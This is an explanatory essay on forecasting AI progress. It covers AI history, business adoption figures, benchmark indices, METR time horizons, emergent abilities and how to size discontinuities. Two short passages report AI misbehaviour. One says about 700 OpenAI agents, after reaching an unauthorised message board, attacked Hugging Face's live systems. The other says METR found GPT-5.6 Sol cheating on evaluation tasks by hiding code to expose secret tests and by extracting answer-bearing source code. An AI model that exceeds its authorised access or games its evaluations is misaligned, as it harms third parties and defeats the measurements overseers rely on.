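# Forecasting the next waves of AI progress: why more may come, what form they may take, and when

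## What a wave of AI progress is, and the waves so far

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Its progress has been uneven since it began in the 1950s. A wave of AI progress is a period of some years when results improve quickly, usually because researchers have found a new method or a new use for an old one. Progress slows when the same effort brings smaller gains, and it stays slow until researchers find another method. Many people picture a wave as an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top.

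The systems behind the recent waves all use deep learning. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a deep-learning system passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections (the weights) when the output is wrong, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model, a system that produces text, begins with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the internet. A pretraining run can use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

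Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers a question or takes a step. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers, and its written working is called its chain of thought. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

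### Hand-written rules, two winters, and deep learning

In the first decades of AI, programmers wrote knowledge into their programs by hand. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs by applying rules of logic to symbols. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Similar programs solved puzzles and algebra problems, but they could not handle large ones, because the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the solution. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council. British funding shrank, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its support at about the same time. Historians call this slump, which lasted from about 1974 to 1980, the first "AI winter".

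Expert systems brought funding back to AI. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, checked and completed customers' orders for computers. The wave slowed because extracting the rules took expensive labour, large collections of them were hard to maintain, and a system could fail abruptly on a case its builders had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, and a second AI winter lasted into the 1990s.

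The next wave began in 2012 with neural networks, a decades-old technique that could now be trained with much more data and computing power. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips of the kind found in gaming computers, and entered it in the ImageNet contest, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years deep learning had become the dominant method in speech recognition and machine translation. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined deep networks with reinforcement learning and search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The weakness of these systems was that each network learned only the task for which someone had collected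 examples, and people often had to label the examples by hand.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

Pretraining removed the need for labelled data, because the model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. It also produced one model for many tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise or answer questions after reading a short instruction or a few examples, with no further training for the task. ChatGPT, released to the public in November 2022, used a descendant of GPT-3. For several years developers improved their models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more data with more compute.

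By 2024, many observers expected the gains from scaling up pretraining to run out, because each step up cost far more than the last and the supply of good text is finite. Whether they did is less clear than people on either side tend to admit. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Scaling up pretraining is thus no longer the main source of gains, though they add that more pretraining compute continues to improve models.

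OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024, was the first widely available reasoning model. Its main ingredient, reinforcement learning, was again an old technique put to a new use. Because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, developers could train models on huge numbers of such problems without a person marking each attempt. Performance now depended on inference compute as well as training compute. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a research model named s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose as it spent longer on each answer. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But each answer costs more, the model's working can wander or repeat itself, and the clearest gains have come in fields where someone can verify the steps.

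Agents depend as much on engineering as on training. Developers surround a model with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it memory and tools and lets it plan. At the end of 2025, the results were still modest. The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not do independent multi-day projects or mathematics that needs novel insight.

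That list was soon out of date. In August 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), an unreleased Claude model from the AI company Anthropic coordinated about sixty subordinate agents on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 about where certain zeros of a function lie. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie on the predicted line, up from about 42% in the best earlier result. A computer has checked the proof step by step. In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing that proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Long unsupervised work also has risks. In July, some 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had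 found their way onto an unauthorised message board took part in an attack on the live systems of the company Hugging Face.

The time it takes to check results may slow this wave. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of commercially available coding agents a short description of a research field, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Until someone does that review, the experiment is stronger evidence of how much research agents can produce than of how good it is.

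### Other ways to count

The sequence above runs from symbolic programs and expert systems through deep learning, language models and reasoning models to agents, but others divide this history quite differently. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) treats all of modern AI as a single wave, the fourth in fifty years after personal computing, the internet and mobile networks. He defines a wave by which human task becomes automatic and how widely people can use the result, so a new training method within AI does not count as one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find several waves between 2022 and 2026 in programming tools alone: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assignment unattended.

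A third observer could reasonably say that deep learning since 2012 is one long wave, and that reasoning models and agents are refinements of it. No fact settles how to count the waves, but the choice affects forecasts, so two people who agree on everything that has happened can still disagree about the next wave. Someone who counts language models, reasoning models and agents separately sees three new waves in about five years and will tend to expect another soon, while someone who counts only deep learning has no start date more recent than 2012 to go by.

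### Capability, adoption and economic change

Predictions that the next wave will be "disruptive" are also ambiguous, because the word can refer to a new capability appearing, people adopting it, or the economy changing. These events can be years apart.

Adoption is the easiest of these to follow in official figures. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, the U.S. Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the measured share. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to figures compiled by the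 consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The Bureau changed its wording again after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Willison (2026) documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share of firms answering yes barely moved in the first survey afterwards, at 24.2%, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* records a rise in "do not know" from 9.6% to 13.9%. If the results from all three wordings are plotted as one line, they show a jump at the end of 2025 that came from a change in the question.

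The measured level of adoption depends just as much on who counts as an adopter. Most American firms are small, and large firms use AI more. In Willison's chart, the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI had reached 40.7% by early October 2026, averaged over six surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. AI use is more common among individuals than among firms overall. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of people reported using generative AI for work.

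Economic effects trail further behind. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Light use is one likely reason, as the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge the effects on the labour market and aggregate productivity to be small so far. All three sources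 mostly predate the agents of the second half of 2026, so they describe the effects of earlier waves.

The lag also appears among people who use AI heavily, so light use cannot fully explain it. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their output. With all three generations of tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes). They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newest tools because, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*,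 the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the unattended agents, which cannot publish software directly. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, so most of the gap between commits and releases remains.

The authors' explanation is that writing code is one stage in a chain, and people still do much of the reviewing, testing and publishing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard textbook formula shows how tight such a limit can be. Let X be the code, H the human effort and Y the finished output, and give the two inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration:

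Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When X and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code from there while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. This limit rises when AI also takes over some of the human stages, so a later wave could have a much larger economic effect than an earlier one without being a larger advance in capability.

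Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps from mid-2025 but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them; the data are not enough to determine which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where some of the benefit may lie.

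A forecast of the next wave of AI progress has to explain why to expect another wave, what form it would take, and when it would arrive. The date is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says whether it refers to when a capability first appears, when people adopt it, or when it affects the economy.

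## Choosing a measure of capability

A forecaster who predicts a capability by a certain date also has to say how to measure it. The choice matters because the same models can seem to improve steadily on one measure and suddenly on another. Most forecasts use the score on a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which expresses task difficulty in hours of human work.

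### Single benchmarks

A benchmark score lies between 0 and 100%. While a benchmark is much too hard, models can improve a great deal and still fail almost every task. Once they can do some of the tasks, the score climbs quickly, then flattens again when only a few tasks are left. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

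The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a simple description of this curve, where x is the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. As x rises in equal steps from −3 to 3, the score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The same amount of progress adds 7 percentage points at either end of the range and 23 in the middle.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose along almost the whole curve in fourteen months. The best score was about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 98% in OpenAI's announcement. If capability had risen at a constant rate over those months, the logistic formula implies that the score would have climbed from 20% to 80% in about six of them, which would have looked like a jump to someone who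 saw only that stretch.

The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected errors in the problems after the first score and before the second. Faulty questions can lower scores, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Tier 4 is now of little use for forecasting the next wave, because even a far better model than Astra could score only 2.4 points higher.

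### Combining benchmarks into an index

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch, put models and benchmarks on one scale by applying the same curve to many tests at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and the score rises steeply over a narrow range of capability.

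This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1, and X has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on X, so its capability is about 2. It scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty is also about 2. Model B has never taken X but scores 73% on Y, so its capability is about 3, one unit above Y's difficulty. The formula then predicts that B would score about 95% on X.

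The method needs many overlapping results because a single result cannot determine both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. The calculation did not use release dates, so the index's steady rise over time is not built into the method.

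The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the last two with high reasoning settings. This places o1 about two thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but we can't tell from the scale what a model scoring 3 could do. Epoch publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

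One number cannot describe every skill. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A large improvement in one such skill might barely change the index. The index also leaves out speed and price, and the benchmarks behind it lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

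Another weakness affects the newest models most. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates a benchmark's difficulty when the benchmark is new and nearly all its scores are close to zero. These hard new benchmarks best separate the leading models, so early capability estimates for those models may shift as more results come in.

### Time horizons

A percentage has an upper limit, so it cannot show whether progress is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains that METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, devised the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually finishes them much faster.

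For the original version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts and estimated the remaining times themselves. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

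p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates were mostly within the earlier margins of error.

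Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a sixth if β is 0.77. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer.

Length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length.

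*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether agents' success rates fall exponentially with task length, like the decay of a radioactive sample over time. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, that alone would make its 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.32. The measured gaps are wider, which suggests that differences between tasks of the same length also contribute.

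Some of the gap comes from the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, and the fitted curve becomes shallower to accommodate the failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When the analyst changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell to 9 hours.

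The 80% horizon is thus not a separate measurement of reliability. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. According to the same post, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than the whole current suite contains.

Measuring capability in human time can also create a jump. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI systems, so a small improvement could move a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are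 tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method on all twelve of the scores they used. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods nearly agree. They also estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling found it almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong. Forecasters lose little by using it to measure how fast models are improving, but they should be wary of claims that depend on a model having passed an exact number of minutes.

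Individual estimates are very uncertain. METR's January post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A handful of tasks can change an estimate substantially. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The estimates also mostly describe software work. When METR measured horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

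### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights) and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, when performance rose sharply. If important abilities generally arrive this way, forecasters can't predict them by extending a trend line.

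Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. Consider an answer that takes 50 steps and earns credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-step accuracy multiplied by itself 50 times:

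- At 90% accuracy per step, 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5%.
- At 95%, it is about 7.7%.
- At 99%, it is about 60.5%.

Per-step accuracy has risen by only nine points in total, but the model has gone from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the leap became a smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other grading multiple-choice answers as right or wrong. They also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

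The reply convincingly explains where many of the leaps came from, but it leaves forecasters with several problems. Smooth progress can still bring a sudden change in what people can use, because a program that crashes on its last line may be useless even if 98% of it is correct. Partial credit gives advance warning only if forecasters already know which partial score to follow and what level is enough. Both papers mostly compare models of different sizes built in a similar way, so they offer little help with a change of method, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which can raise capability without a larger model.

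Some leaps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on certain benchmarks stayed at chance level until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that register small improvements. Developers can measure prediction error during training, so the threshold is useful to forecasters, but someone first has to find it for each ability.

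Work from 2025 gives each side some support. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt) found that apparent leaps faded as models got more practice on the kind of task in the test. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. At some sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not. The share that learned it changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden leap.

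In a related case, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in 2026, the horizon leaps while ability rises steadily. Researchers on both sides can accept that scoring creates some leaps and that others are real for the people who use the models. It is still unclear how often something measurable changes early enough to give warning of a leap.

### Cheating and test conditions

Scoring rules must also cover behaviour the designers did not intend. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In some tasks the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

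| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of attempts. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

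For ARC-AGI-3, the uncertainty comes from the harness, the software that presents a task to the model and passes back its actions. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, and it compares how many actions models and people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it becomes too long.

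OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI enabled the two settings. OpenAI's explanation is that the original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. This explanation is plausible, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with it.

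Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

The adapted harness also hides differences, because Astra's scores are so close to 100%. They range only from 98.0% to 99.9% across the five settings from low to maximum reasoning effort, and Astra still gets 96.7% with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, scores across the same range of settings go from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one is closer to what a customer would get.

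### Criteria for choosing

The measure should cover the work being forecast. A time horizon for software tasks is a reasonable basis for a claim about programming, but a poor one for a claim about robots. The success rate should also suit the use. Work that succeeds about half the time may be useful if a person can check it easily, but some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, according to METR's January post.

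A measure also needs room to record future progress. Even a benchmark on which the best model scores 5% today can run out of room quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. For longer forecasts, an index is usually better because its maintainers can add harder benchmarks and use the older ones to compare new models with earlier ones. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but it cannot reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon until METR adds longer tasks.

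Equal gains on a measure should represent roughly equal improvements in capability across its range. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking this by plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its label, which for METR is the time a human takes to complete the task. If difficulty hardly changes over part of the range, a large gain there deserves less weight. The margin of error also matters. METR's intervals have typically been a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, so the time horizon is better for showing change over several years than for ranking two models released in the same month.

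The forecaster should write down the test conditions in advance: the version of the tasks, the harness, the spending limit, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. A prediction that some model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 was right with one harness and wrong with the other.

A second measure that works differently can also help explain a sudden jump in scores. If scores for complete answers jump while partial scores and the capability index rise steadily, the scoring rule is the likely cause. If several measures jump together under unchanged conditions, the models have probably improved faster than before.

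## Sizing a jump and counting how often jumps happen

After choosing a measure, a forecaster can use its past values to work out how abrupt earlier advances were and how often such advances come. Researchers often call an abrupt advance a discontinuity, but they use the word for a jump, a break in trend, or a lot of change in a short time, and predicting one of these does not mean predicting the others.

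A jump is a single result well above what the earlier trend predicted. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It did not make ships grow faster afterward, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

A break in trend is a lasting change in the rate of progress. For example, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years soon after it, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts.

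Progress can also be fast without any jump or break in the trend. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year while staying on its trend. Unlike a jump, this growth is predictable from the trend, but governments and companies would still have only that year to respond.

Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and a break in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores from earlier ones. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the new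 rate is uncertain.

The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models to work under these limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

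### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came:

jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) / growth of the trend per year

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, so the trend predicts 610 today. An invention takes it to 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. If the measure had instead stood still for a century and then caught up with its trend all at once, the jump would be zero.

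The same sum works for the reasoning model o1-preview. On the ECI, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview at 135.8 that September, using data from September 2026. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both set records when they came out. Between them the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. If that line continues for the twelve weeks to o1-preview's release, it reaches 130.7:

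jump = (135.8 − 130.7) / 3.0 = 1.7 years

In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.2. With that edition, the slope is 3.3 points a year and the jump is 1.4 years, so o1-preview seems to have come about a year and a half early.

The jump is smaller with another reasonable baseline. Using the older edition, Epoch found that the record rose by about 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024. A line rising at that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 131.9 by September 2024, and o1-preview is only 0.5 years ahead of it.

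The slopes differ mainly because the lines start at different points. The news site The Decoder points out that GPT-4 was an outlier when OpenAI launched it, and Epoch AI calculates that it held the record for roughly a year. A line that begins at GPT-4 therefore starts high and looks flat afterwards. The line that begins in December 2021 also includes the rise to GPT-4, with a gain of about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later. But the scores for models from before 2023 are based on few benchmarks, and Epoch advises caution with them.

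| Baseline | Points a year | Predicted score, September 2024 | Size of o1-preview's jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 1.7 years |
| Line through all record-setting models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 132.6 | 0.5 years |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.3 | 131.9 | 0.5 years |
| Epoch's rate after April 2024, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.5 | 133.6 | 0.1 years |

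The second baseline includes models released up to five months after o1-preview, so nobody could have used it at the time. If progress had already sped up in April 2024, as the last baseline assumes, o1-preview was about seven weeks early and the jump almost disappears. That assumption is doubtful, because Epoch required the lines before and after the break to meet. Such a model can only show a jump as a change of slope, so part of the faster growth that Epoch dates to April may really be the jump in September.

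The score itself is uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and the bottom of that range is slightly below the line for models without reasoning. Epoch also calculated a 90% range for the next record on that line. For mid-September 2024 it was about 127 to 138, which includes o1-preview's score, so someone who saw only that result could have attributed it to ordinary variation. The full o1 model settled the question in December by scoring 142.7, above the upper limit of 139.2 for that date.

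These figures may move again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces that Epoch switched the index to a new statistical method in November 2026.

AI Impacts has rules that limit a researcher's choice of baseline. It treats a trend as a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly have another shape, and after a jump it waits for a second fast result before adopting a faster rate. The choice still requires judgement, so a forecaster who reports the size of a jump should also state the baseline, and preferably give the size under a second baseline.

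### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so even a 1.7-year jump is far too small. At 3.0 points a year, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required an ECI score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A field that is already moving quickly can therefore change a great deal without a jump that AI Impacts would count.

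The group wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they tend to occur. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. It then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. It excluded measures that anyone could make up to show a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

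AI Impacts counted a jump of at least a hundred years as large, and a jump as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new value departed from it. It found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

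An invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no advance on a closely related one. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for explosives in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power. The 1858 telegraph cable was about 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

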